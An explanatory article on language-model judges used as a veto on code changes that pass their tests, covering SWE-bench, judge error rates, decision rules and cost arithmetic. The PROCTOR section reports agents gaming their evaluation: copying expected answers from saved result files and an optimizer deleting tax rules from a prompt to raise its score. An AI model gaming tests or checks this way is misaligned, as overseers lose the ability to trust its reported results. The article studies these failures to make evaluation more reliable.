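# Language-model judges as a veto on code that passes its tests

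## What tests and language-model judges each decide

Most software projects run automated tests on a code change before accepting it. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A change can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. One remedy is to have a language model read every change that passes and reject the ones it finds faulty. A change is then accepted only if it passes the tests and the model does not object, and the model cannot overrule a failed test. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from program repair (software that proposes fixes for bugs), coding agents and short programming exercises.

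### Tests, patches and coding agents

A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function. It runs the function on an input and compares the output with a value the programmer wrote down beforehand, a comparison called an assertion. A *test suite* is all of a program's tests, including broader ones that exercise several parts at once. Running a suite takes little compute, and the result rarely depends on who runs it, but a pass shows only that the code gave the expected outputs on the inputs tested.

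A *patch* is a change to existing code, written as a list of lines to delete and lines to add. It can be as small as the sample patch in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, which changes one line of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to add a fourth kind of error to a list of three. A *coding agent* is a language model working inside a scaffold, which is a framework of tools and prompts for editing files and moving around directories (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Given a bug report, the agent works through the code over many steps and returns a patch.

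*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models do this on 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task starts from an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, which a developer had already resolved. From roughly 90,000 past changes, the researchers kept those that resolved an issue, edited the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.

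A program grades each patch by applying it to a copy of the project inside a container, a sealed environment with the right software installed, and running two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests, about nine per task on average, fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The *pass-to-pass* tests already passed on the old code, and they check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. Half the tasks have more than 50 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that will not apply is not graded.

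Much of the research on judges uses SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench released in 2024. Three people checked each task for a clear description and fair tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists a growing number of variants, including ones for Java, issues that contain images, and longer tasks.

Nobody reads the patch in this procedure. "Resolved" means that the required tests passed, and Brand and Denain point out that a patch can pass them while adding new bugs that no test covers. Below, a *candidate* is any program or patch being considered for acceptance, and a *passing candidate* is one that has passed all its required tests, whether or not it is correct.

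### What a judge receives and returns

A *judge* is a language model that reads a requirement and a candidate and decides whether the candidate is acceptable. A *veto* is a judge's rejection of a candidate that passes its tests. Judges also do other jobs, and *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers them all. Under this definition, a judge takes the type of evaluation (scoring one item alone, comparing two, or ranking several), the criteria, the items to evaluate and, optionally, a reference such as a known good solution. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A veto needs only one candidate, correctness as the single criterion, and a yes or no result.

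In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave their judges little more than a requirement and a Python function. The prompt told the model to act as a senior software engineer and answer YES or NO. Longer versions also asked for the reason for a NO, and then for corrected code. The judges ran no code and saw no test results.

Other researchers give the judge more information. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) supplied the bug description, the patch and a rubric, which lists what a valid fix for that bug has to do. Their sample rubric, for a bug involving a variable with no starting value, specifies the variable, the value and the file to change. A model drafted 50 rubrics, and developers corrected the 44 that needed it. The judge returned its thoughts, a label of VALID or INVALID, and a short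 justification.

In one experiment in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), the judge was also given the developers' fix, the test code and the full repository, and had to decide whether the candidate was equivalent to that fix. This question is easier, but it arises mostly in research because a project that already has the right fix has little need for a candidate.

A judge can also be given test output. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the judge the value the code returned for each one, the expected value and whether they matched. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let the judge run commands and write its own tests, but withheld the official fix and the tests that decided the score. Their prompt allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or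 a functional defect that matters, and remarks on style, security or speed went into a separate feedback field. A judge with these tools does some of the testing itself, so "the judge" can mean anything from a model that reads ten lines once to an agent that works in a full copy of the project.

Some judges also report a confidence. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), the judge saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and answered RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED with a probability, so a user could act only on the more confident rejections. Judges occasionally return unreadable answers. Li asked once more and counted a second unreadable answer as a rejection, whereas Farrag excluded unreadable answers from the rates. Under a veto rule, the natural reading is that no veto took place and the test result stands.

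### Two candidates for one small function

Suppose a shop needs a function that returns its *n* newest orders, newest first, with the lower order number first when orders have the same date. The test suite has two tests. One supplies orders from 1, 2 and 3 March, sets *n* to 2, and checks that the function returns the orders of 3 March and 2 March. The other sets *n* to 0 and checks that the function returns an empty list. Neither test contains two orders with the same date.

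```python
# Candidate A
def newest(orders, n):
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o.date, reverse=True)[:n]

# Candidate B
def newest(orders, n):
    by_number = sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o.number)
    return sorted(by_number, key=lambda o: o.date, reverse=True)[:n]
```

Candidate A sorts by date and takes the first *n*. It passes both tests, but it is wrong. If order 7 and order 5 are both from 3 March and listed in that sequence, a request for the single newest order should return order 5. Python's sort keeps items with equal dates in their original sequence, so Candidate A returns order 7 without raising an error.

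Candidate B is correct but looks odd. It sorts by number and then sorts the result by date, where most programmers would have written one sort on a combined key. The second sort keeps the order numbers in sequence within each day, because of the same property of Python's sort that causes Candidate A's error, so Candidate B returns order 5. A hasty reader may wrongly think that the second sort undoes the first.

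A judge then reads both. It vetoes Candidate A because the requirement has a rule for ties and the code never uses the order number, and it gives orders 7 and 5 as a counterexample. The tests could not have caught this error, but anyone can run the counterexample to confirm that the veto is right.

The judge then wrongly vetoes Candidate B because the function does not check whether *n* is negative. When *n* is −1, the function returns everything except the last order, but the requirement contains no rule about negative numbers, so a correct program need not handle them. Jin and Chen saw enough rejections of this type to give them their own category, "Added Requirement". Tong and Zhang, whose 2024 work Farrag cites, likewise found a language-model evaluator too strict because it required error handling that the task did not need.

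A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Candidate A lacks the check for negative numbers too, and if a judge rejected it for that reason alone, any study that counts only verdicts would treat the rejection as correct.

### The four outcomes and their names

A passing candidate is either correct or faulty, and the judge either vetoes it or lets it through.

| Passing candidate | Judge lets it through | Judge vetoes it |
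|---|---|---|
| Correct (such as Candidate B) | Correct acceptance | **False rejection** |
| Faulty (such as Candidate A) | **Missed fault** | Correct veto |

The rate of false rejection, *r*, is the share of correct passing candidates that the judge vetoes. The rate of missed faults, *m*, is the share of faulty passing candidates that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators. If 40 correct and 10 faulty candidates pass the tests, and the judge vetoes 4 of the correct ones and 7 of the faulty ones, then *r* is 4/40, or 10%, and *m* is 3/10, or 30%.

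The literature has no settled names for these errors, and papers use the most common term, "false positive", with opposite meanings. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their false positive is buggy code that the judge accepted, and their false negative is correct code that it rejected. Li uses the terms the same way, as do Shi and colleagues, whose positive label is VALID. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) also follows this convention, defining a false negative as an acceptable patch that the judge rejected.

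Work on program repair often does the reverse. *Invalidator* (2023) looks for "overfitting" patches, which satisfy the tests without being correct, so a false positive is a correct patch that gets rejected. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) uses the term the same way. In *PatchZero* (2023) and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), however, the false positives are the overfitting patches themselves, which makes them errors of the tests, before any judge evaluates them. Shen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "false success" for a wrong patch accepted and "false alarm" for a correct one rejected.

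A "false positive rate of 10%" may therefore mean that a judge rejects a tenth of the good patches or accepts a tenth of the bad ones. From here on, every figure is given in the table's terms, even where the source used different ones.

Even after a study's terms are translated, its figures may not apply to a veto, because the faulty code it used may not have passed its tests. Li measured how often judges accept patches that had failed. The buggy programs that Farrag kept all fail the strongest tests available for them, and most fail the ordinary tests too. Under a veto rule, code that fails its required tests never reaches the judge, and faults that tests catch may well be easier to spot than faults they miss. Acceptance rates on code that failed its tests therefore show something about how well a judge detects faults, but they are not *m*. False-rejection rates are safer to apply, since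 correct code normally passes its tests.

### When the reference label is wrong

To count these errors, a researcher has to know which candidates are faulty. The *reference label* is the verdict on a candidate that the researcher treats as the truth, and it comes from stronger tests, human experts or another model. If the label for Candidate A came from the shop's two tests, the researcher would count Candidate A as correct and the judge's well-founded veto as a false rejection.

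Judges sometimes correctly reject code that passes its tests. Farrag reran a study by Jin and Chen, who had taken many of their programs from MBPP, a widely used set of exercises. The test code they released for those programs defined assertions but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. After an audit removed the doubtful labels, further checks still found 79 defective programs among those marked correct. In one batch of 39 such programs, each rejected by at least one judge, a judge had identified the actual defect in 29. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also reports a few cases in which a judge correctly rejected code that had passed its tests.

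Stronger tests can make the opposite error and reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a sound fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and some because their tests are so thin that incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cuts the set from 731 tasks to 642.

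Many labels for passing patches come from SWE-ABS, a project that adds tougher tests to SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the project's review of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests depended on particular behaviour of the official fix. Those tests were revised or removed. After this clean-up, Shen and colleagues still changed 11 of the 90 labels they had taken from SWE-ABS. Eight patches marked wrong became correct, nearly all because the failing test checked a detail that the issue never specified, and three marked correct became wrong because of an input that no test supplied. Li calls test outcomes "reference standards, not ground truth", which seems right.

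Reviewers may disagree with a label whether a model or a person assigned it. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, models from two families marked patches as faulty. Two authors checked 15 of these patches by hand, and one agreed that 10 were faulty while the other agreed that 12 were. Shi and colleagues had three developers assess 52 passing patches, each using their own rubric. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters using shared rubrics reached 0.66.

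## The veto rule and why the judge cannot create success

Let *T* be the test result, true when a candidate passes every required test, and let *V* be the veto, true when the judge rejects the candidate. The veto rule combines them in one line:

```
accept = T AND NOT V
```

Of the four possible combinations, only one ends in acceptance.

| | Judge vetoes | Judge does not veto |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Reject | Accept |
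| Tests fail | Reject | Reject |

A program needs only a few more lines to apply the rule. Here `judge_mode` is a setting that the project's owner chooses:

```python
def decide(candidate, requirement):
    if not passes_all_tests(candidate):
        return "reject"
    if judge_mode == "off":
        return "accept"
    verdict = ask_judge(requirement, candidate)
    record(candidate, verdict)
    if judge_mode == "blocking" and verdict == "unacceptable":
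        return "reject"
    return "accept"
```

Candidate A from the shop example passes both tests, but the judge vetoes it. A version that listed the oldest orders first would fail the first test and never reach the judge.

### Why the accepted set can only shrink

The judge can only remove candidates from *P*, the set of candidates that pass the tests, so the accepted candidates are always a subset of *P*. This holds for any judge, however poor. A judge that approved everything would leave *P* unchanged, and one that decided by coin toss would remove about half of it, but neither could add a candidate that the tests had rejected.

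Adding a judge therefore never raises the number of correct or faulty candidates that a project accepts, but it can raise the share of accepted candidates that are faulty. Suppose 40 correct and 10 faulty candidates pass the tests, so 20% of the passing code is faulty. If a bad judge vetoes 20 of the correct candidates and 2 of the faulty ones, 20 correct and 8 faulty candidates remain, and 29% of the accepted code is faulty.

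*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives a formal version of the subset argument for fact checking. Xu studied language models that read evidence about a claim and answer that the evidence supports it, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The study focused on firm answers ("supports" or "refutes") given in error when the evidence points both ways. A panel of three models made this error on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu compared two ways of screening the panel's firm answers. The first accepted an answer if the panel's average confidence reached a threshold. The second used the same threshold, but first had a separate model split the claim into parts, and changed the answer to "conflicting" if the evidence on any part was mixed.

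Xu proves in a "monotonic veto" lemma that, at any fixed threshold, the firm answers that survive both an extra stage and the threshold are a subset of those that survive the threshold alone. This is because the threshold is the same in both cases, and the extra stage can only remove answers before they reach it. In code, the tests correspond to the threshold and the judge to the extra stage.

The lemma does not guarantee that the veto helps, and Xu's measured gain over the threshold alone was modest, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Xu also tested whether the extra stage's *k* vetoes did better than chance by comparing them with vetoes of 2,000 random sets of *k* firm answers. The same comparison would suit a code judge, since a judge that vetoes a tenth of passing candidates should at least remove more faults than vetoing a random tenth would.

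The guarantee that a judge cannot create success holds only for a fixed candidate and a fixed test result *T*. Some judges return corrected code along with their objection. That code is a new candidate and has to be tested like any other. A judge that can edit a failing test or dismiss it as unreliable can change *T* and so turn a failure into a success.

Retries weaken the veto, although every accepted version is still guaranteed to have passed the tests. When an agent reads the judge's objection and tries again, a faulty program has another chance to be accepted. If a judge misses 30% of faulty candidates that pass the tests, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits three such candidates has a 66% chance of getting at least one accepted.

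### Off, advisory or blocking

A project can turn the judge off or run it in advisory or blocking mode. When the judge is off, acceptance depends only on the tests. In advisory mode, the judge reads each passing candidate and records its opinion, but the candidate is accepted regardless. An objection counts as a veto only in blocking mode. Advisory mode works well as a trial because developers can check a few weeks of recorded objections to see how many were right before any objection can block work.

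The order of the two checks doesn't change the result of an AND, but it affects how much time and money they take. A typical unit test finishes in a fraction of a second, while each judge call takes longer and costs money, so it makes sense to run the tests first and judge only the code that passes. When the tests are slow, it can make sense to run the judge first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that improves the written instructions of other AI agents and tests them by running an agent on a whole set of cases. In one round with 100 cases, this evaluation used about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while diagnosing failures, drafting a change and judging it used about 15,000 in total. PROCTOR therefore runs some nearly free mechanical checks first, then the judge, and then the full evaluation.

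The judge will sometimes time out or return an answer that the program cannot read. The candidate has already passed its tests, so the program can accept or reject it without breaking the guarantee that all accepted code has passed. Rejecting it blocks good code for a reason unrelated to the code, but if the program accepts candidates whenever the judge fails, a long outage disables the veto without anyone noticing. A sensible default is to ask the judge again after a technical failure. If that also fails, the program accepts the candidate on its test result and logs the case as an error, separately from the approvals. For changes where a mistake would be serious, a person can review the candidate instead.

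Retries must not be used to get a better verdict. Xu allowed one retry per request, only after a network or server error and never because an answer was unwelcome or unreadable. Of 1,140 requests in one experiment, 21 needed a retry, and all 21 retries succeeded.

Wahi shows what can happen when a program hides unreadable answers. An early prototype tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 by rewriting the judge's instructions and keeping whichever version came closest to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no scores, and the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore chose the broken instructions, but a human audit caught the mistake.

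### PROCTOR and AuditKIT

PROCTOR applies the same logic as the veto rule to changes in a prompt, the text that tells an AI agent how to do its job. Wahi ran it over several months on ten sets of cases, nine from contract and compliance review and one on code quality. One language model, the Critic, diagnoses the cases that the agent got wrong. Another, the Optimizer, drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, judges the draft. None of them can edit the prompt. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, is the only component with tools, and it applies a change only after these steps:

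1. Four mechanical checks run on the draft. It may add at most one example and edit at most two instructions (five if the Critic has called for restructuring). It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the changed prompt must still load and ask for the same output format.
2. The Teacher reads the draft and grades whether it is general, well structured and concise, and whether the agent could carry it out. A rejection at this point blocks the change.
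3. The Orchestrator applies the change and runs the agent again. It keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

Wahi calls the Teacher an "advisor", but in the terms used above it is a blocking judge. It can stop a change by objecting, but its approval cannot override a failed mechanical check. Step 3 goes beyond the veto rule by measuring what the approved change does.

A rejected draft goes back to the Optimizer with the reason. If the Teacher rejected it, the revised draft starts again from the mechanical checks. If the pass rate fell, the Critic studies the newly failed cases first. Each loop allows three attempts, after which the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

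In about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by the mechanical parts of the system. Six were changes that passed the mechanical checks and got the Teacher's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These are missed faults in the sense of the previous section, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of harmful drafts that the Teacher stopped. Three more drafts told the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The other two events were the placeholder incident and a run that passed a case designed to be impossible. The total slightly overstates what the mechanical checks caught, since by Wahi's own account a person caught the placeholder.

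Wahi acknowledges several weaknesses in the design. The Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples, but the mechanical check allowed only one, so the Optimizer may have followed its instructions exactly when it wrote the two drafts that were rejected for too many examples. The scan for forbidden commands catches only the phrasings on its list. The Optimizer also has access to earlier objections while it revises, so a draft that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit this particular Teacher better. Wahi limits the retries partly for that reason.

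The mechanical scoring also went wrong. In early runs, agents found files of saved results, read the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. In another run, a fault in the data pipeline had marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. An agent that correctly flagged the missing clauses was marked wrong, so the Optimizer deleted the tax rules from its prompt to raise the score. Test results are reliable only if the expected answers are correct and hidden from the agents. Wahi now includes a case in each set that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

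AuditKIT gives the judge less power than PROCTOR does. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a library for measuring language models and agents. Where possible, AuditKIT decides whether an agent completed a task by checking a real effect, such as the final state of the system the agent worked on. A judge can also give an opinion on whether the task looks complete, but only in advisory mode, so it can't change a verified success to a failure or a verified failure to a success. The library records any disagreement between the judge and the verified outcome, and these are the cases most worth having a person review.

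Arora and colleagues are similarly careful with missing evidence. They record the outcome as "unknown" rather than "failure" if there is no final state to check, and they treat an unreadable verdict from a judge as an error rather than a score of zero. For some tasks, they let a judge decide the outcome by comparing the agent's work with a written criterion, after an optional check of the final state. This is reasonable where no mechanical check exists, but the veto rule's guarantee then covers only what the optional check covers.

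### Adding the judge's score to the test score

Other designs let a judge do more than veto. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent write 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified and then needed to pick one to submit. They had no trusted tests for the new behaviour, so they trained a model to write some. They also trained a judge model, which read the patch and the agent's record of its work and returned a probability that the patch was correct.

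A patch's test score was the number of generated tests it passed, or zero if another patch did better on the project's existing tests. To compute the combined score, a program first discarded every patch outside the judge's top few, then added the judge's probability to each remaining patch's test score. It submitted the patch with the highest sum.

Each passed test adds 1 to a patch's score and the judge's probability adds at most 1, so in the sum the judge does little more than break ties. It has more influence in the first step, which keeps only the patches it ranks highest. Suppose patch X passes nine generated tests and the judge gives it a probability of 0.95, while patch Y passes ten and gets 0.40. If both survive the first step, Y wins by 10.40 to 9.95. If Y falls outside the judge's top few, X is submitted even though it failed a test that Y passed. Under the veto rule, the judge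 could reject Y but could not accept X.

In this setting, choosing by the combined score solved 51.0% of tasks, compared with 43.7% for tests alone and 42.8% for the judge alone. A perfect choice among the 26 patches would have solved 64.4%. Discarding patches outside the judge's top few accounted for a small part of the gain, since the combined score solved 49.8% without that step. The 51.0% is out of date, since by February 2026 OpenAI put the best result on the same benchmark at 80.9%, but the comparison between the selection rules is still informative.

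It made sense to let the judge outweigh tests here because the tests were poor. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. A few tests failed correct patches and passed wrong ones. But the judge relied heavily on the agent's account of the work. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the patch. For one wrong patch that the judge approved, Jain and colleagues found its attention concentrated on passages where the agent said that the fix worked. A project has much less reason to let a judge outweigh tests that its developers wrote and trust.

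### The same judge under two decision rules

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) compared rules for using a judge's preferences, keeping the judge and the candidate answers fixed. The task was question answering, not code. For each of 30 questions that need facts from several documents, a small model wrote four answers and a 7-billion-parameter model judged them. Taking the most common answer got 6 questions right. Letting the judge make the final choice got 3 right, fewer than always taking the first answer (4).

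Under the researchers' own rule, the most common answer was the default. The judge's choice replaced it only if that choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the default did not. If neither appeared there, a newly derived answer could replace them, but only if it was in the documents. This rule produced 8 correct answers. With the same judge's preferences, accuracy was 10 percentage points lower than that of the most common answer under one rule and 6.7 points higher under the other.

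Those differences are three questions and two questions, and the gain of two could easily be due to chance. The rule departed from the default eight times, four times for the judge's choice and four times for a freshly derived answer. Deriving a fresh answer takes another model call, so the comparison changes more than the judge's authority.

Larger runs showed smaller differences. On 300 questions of the same type, the most common answer was right 15.33% of the time, the judge's choice 15.67% and the new rule's answer 17.33%. On 500 school mathematics problems, the figures were 55.8%, 56.8% and 58.2%. The mathematics version of the rule does not use the judge's preferences. It uses the freshly derived answer if that passes a consistency check, and otherwise the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to limits on what the judge may overrule, but their design does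 not support so broad a claim.

The finding about the unrestricted judge is better supported. Across the 800 questions of the larger runs, a judge with the final say beat a simple vote by at most one percentage point, and in the small run it did harm. The new rule changed no correct default into a wrong answer in the 30 questions, because it required mechanical evidence before the judge could overrule anything. The researchers also recommend that anyone who deploys a judge record what the judge has to overrule, what evidence it needs, and how often its overrides are right and wrong. A team running a veto could keep the same record.

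### Letting the judge replace the tests

The judge has the most power when no test result constrains it. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of one small model on 421 short programming problems. One version was the original, one had been trained further with test results as the reward, and one had been trained further with a judge's verdicts as the reward. In the repeat run, most answers from the two trained versions were not valid Python. Nearly all the invalid answers from the judge-trained version had a bracket error, such as an extra closing parenthesis. Fetanat could not establish the cause, which may have been a fault in loading the trained models.

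The judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen-2.5 family. It received the problem, a reference solution and the answer, but did not run the code. It accepted 83.35% of the judge-trained model's valid answers and 60.56% of the invalid ones. More than half of the answers it accepted from that model were programs that could not run.

Fetanat then counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 answers succeeded, and compared several definitions of success on the same answers.

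| Model version | Answers that are valid Python | Solved, by the judge | Solved, by the judge plus a syntax check | Solved, by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Trained on test results | 36.96% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 33.10% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

The three versions look about equally good by the judge's verdicts alone. A syntax check, which only tests whether Python can parse the program, removes 30 points from the judge-trained version and none from the original. Few mechanical checks take less compute, and this one needs no tests. All 70,239 invalid programs failed the tests, so none would have reached the judge under the veto rule.

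The gap between the judge and the tests is smaller than it looks. Many of the problems did not state the function name that their tests require, so correct answers that used another name failed. Supplying the names raised the share solved from 12.45% to 79.38% in a separate run of the original model on the 257 problems from the affected source. The judge is also several generations old, and a current model would probably detect more of the stray brackets. The judge was still wrong to approve programs that cannot run, whatever the tests require.

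*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in structural engineering. An agent proposes a building's layout and member sizes. A physics engine calculates how the structure would respond to gravity, wind and earthquakes and checks the design against the limits in the building code. The agent revises the design until it meets every limit. The researchers then replaced the engine's verdict with a language model's and changed nothing else. They gave this judge the brief, the limits and the design's dimensions, but none of the engine's calculations.

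With the judge in charge, the agent reported acceptable designs in 49.44% of attempts, but the engine confirmed success in only 20.56% of attempts, so 58% of the accepted designs broke at least one limit. With a stronger model as judge, 57% of acceptances were still wrong. With the engine in charge, 77.78% of attempts succeeded. The judge both accepted bad designs and misdirected the search for good ones, because the agent spent 44% of its evaluations on repairs that the judge had wrongly called for. Checking a ten-line function by reading it is easier than working out a tower's sway in an earthquake from its dimensions, which few people could do, so the size of the effect does not carry over to code.

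The experiment also supports adding a further check after the mechanical one. With one of the underlying models, 91.28% of the designs in the main trial satisfied the engine's limits during the search, but only 35.64% also passed simulations of recorded earthquakes and wind that the agent had not seen, along with a rule about whether the building could be built. Many designs that passed the checks used in the search still had faults, as code that passes its tests can. Jiang and colleagues found those faults with more calculation, and where a further mechanical check is available, it is usually a better choice than a judge.

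### Correct code that fails its tests

A drawback of the veto rule is that it cannot save a correct candidate that the tests wrongly reject, even if the judge correctly identifies the test as wrong. The veto cannot reduce the number of false rejections, and it adds one whenever the judge rejects correct code that passed the tests.

OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified suggests how often a task's tests can reject correct code. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description never gave, like the unmentioned function name in the previous section. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task comes from a change to SymPy that fixed three problems with one function. The description covers only one of them while the tests cover all three, so a model that does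 exactly what the description asks will fail.

Together these two groups make up about 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover another 362 tasks. Trying again is also unlikely to fix such failures. If a test demands a particular function name, nearly every correct patch fails it, however many the agent writes. The patches that do pass may rely on prior knowledge of the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on a task whose tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't mention, its reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

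Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests are too strict and others are too thin. In OpenAI's audit of its 731 tasks, an automated review flagged 200 as broken and engineers flagged 249. Thin tests were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, while the automated review gave that label to 4.1%. A veto can help only with the thin tests, because it cannot pass code that an overly strict test has failed.

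These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary project. Inside a company, the agent can usually read and run the existing tests, so it can find out which function name they use. But the same problem can arise when somebody writes new tests after seeing one particular solution.

The judge cannot overturn a test failure, even when it is confident that the test is wrong. Some failed patches do look correct to a second reviewer, as the section on missed faults discusses, but most code that fails its tests is wrong, so even a good judge with this power would accept a lot of faulty code. Suppose 100 candidates fail and 10 of them are correct. A judge that approves 90% of correct code and 20% of faulty code would accept 9 correct candidates and 18 faulty ones. Those numbers could get worse if an agent learned what kind of code the judge approves. Allowing overrides would also mean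 that the project could no longer guarantee that all the code it accepted had passed its tests.

It is better to repair the test or send the case to a person than to let the judge override a failure. A corrected test helps every later candidate, not just the one an override would have passed. A language model can still do much of the investigation. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had agents inspect each suspect task, run its tests and study how earlier attempts had failed, and a researcher then made the final decision. Engineers who reviewed the tasks separately were, if anything, more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. A project can follow the same procedure on a small scale by having the judge file a report against the test whenever it rates a failed candidate as correct. A developer then decides whether what the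 test checks is actually required. If it isn't, the developer changes the test and runs the candidate again.

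## When a veto improves decisions: the arithmetic

A judge with a veto removes some faulty candidates and some correct ones. Whether this improves decisions depends on the judge's two error rates, how many faulty candidates pass the tests, and how harmful it is to accept a faulty candidate compared with rejecting a correct one.

### The formulas

Let *p* be the share of passing candidates that are correct. The judge wrongly vetoes a share *r* of these and lets through a share *m* of the faulty ones. Every passing candidate therefore falls into one of four groups, whose sizes add up to 1:

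| Passing candidate | Judge lets it through | Judge vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | p(1 − r) | pr |
| Faulty | (1 − p)m | (1 − p)(1 − m) |

Dividing the correct accepted candidates by all the accepted ones gives the share of accepted code that is correct:

```
correct share of accepted code = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)m]
```

The right-hand column gives the veto precision, which is the share of vetoed candidates that are in fact faulty:

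```
veto precision = (1 − p)(1 − m) / [(1 − p)(1 − m) + pr]
```

The share of correct work lost is simply *r*.

The veto's effect on accepted code is easier to see in odds. Before the veto, the odds that a candidate is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*. The veto multiplies those odds by (1 − *r*)/*m*, which improves them whenever 1 − *r* is larger than *m*, that is, whenever *r* + *m* is below 100%. A judge that vetoes at random has an *r* + *m* of exactly 100%, so a judge only has to do better than chance to improve accepted code. The bad judge in the previous section did worse than chance, with an *r* of 50% and an *m* of 80%.

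Better accepted code doesn't by itself justify a veto, because a judge can achieve it while throwing away most of the good work. Let *C_A* be the cost of accepting a faulty candidate and *C_R* the cost of rejecting a correct one. The veto brings a net gain if

```
(1 − p)(1 − m) × C_A  >  p × r × C_R
```

The left side is the damage the veto prevents per passing candidate, and the right side is the damage it causes. If each judge call costs money, the difference has to cover that cost.

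Rearranging the condition shows that the veto improves decisions if *C_A*/*C_R* is larger than the number of correct candidates rejected for each fault caught. Equivalently, the veto's precision must exceed *C_R*/(*C_A* + *C_R*). A team that considers an accepted fault nine times as bad as a lost correct change should want a veto if more than 10% of the judge's rejections are right.

*C_R* depends on what happens after a veto. If the project discards the candidate, *C_R* is the value of the lost work. If an agent tries again, it is roughly the price of another attempt. If a developer reads each vetoed candidate, it is a few minutes of the developer's time, although the developer then spends time on correct vetoes too. *C_A* varies even more, from almost nothing in a throwaway prototype to a great deal in software that handles payments.

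### Two worked cases

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) estimates that 11% of the patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. The first case applies that share to 1,000 passing candidates. It sets *r* to 22% and *m* to 40%, based on the median error rates that Li reports for a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

| Passing candidate | Let through | Vetoed | Total |
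|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 694 | 196 | 890 |
| Faulty | 44 | 66 | 110 |
| Total | 738 | 262 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 66 faults and rejects 196 correct candidates, so its veto precision is 25%. The share of accepted code that is correct rises from 89% to 94%. Because the judge rejects about three correct candidates for every fault it catches, the veto improves decisions only if *C_A* is at least about three times *C_R*. The judge looks more useful if a developer reviews the vetoed candidates instead of discarding them, because about one in four has a fault, compared with one in nine among passing candidates picked at random.

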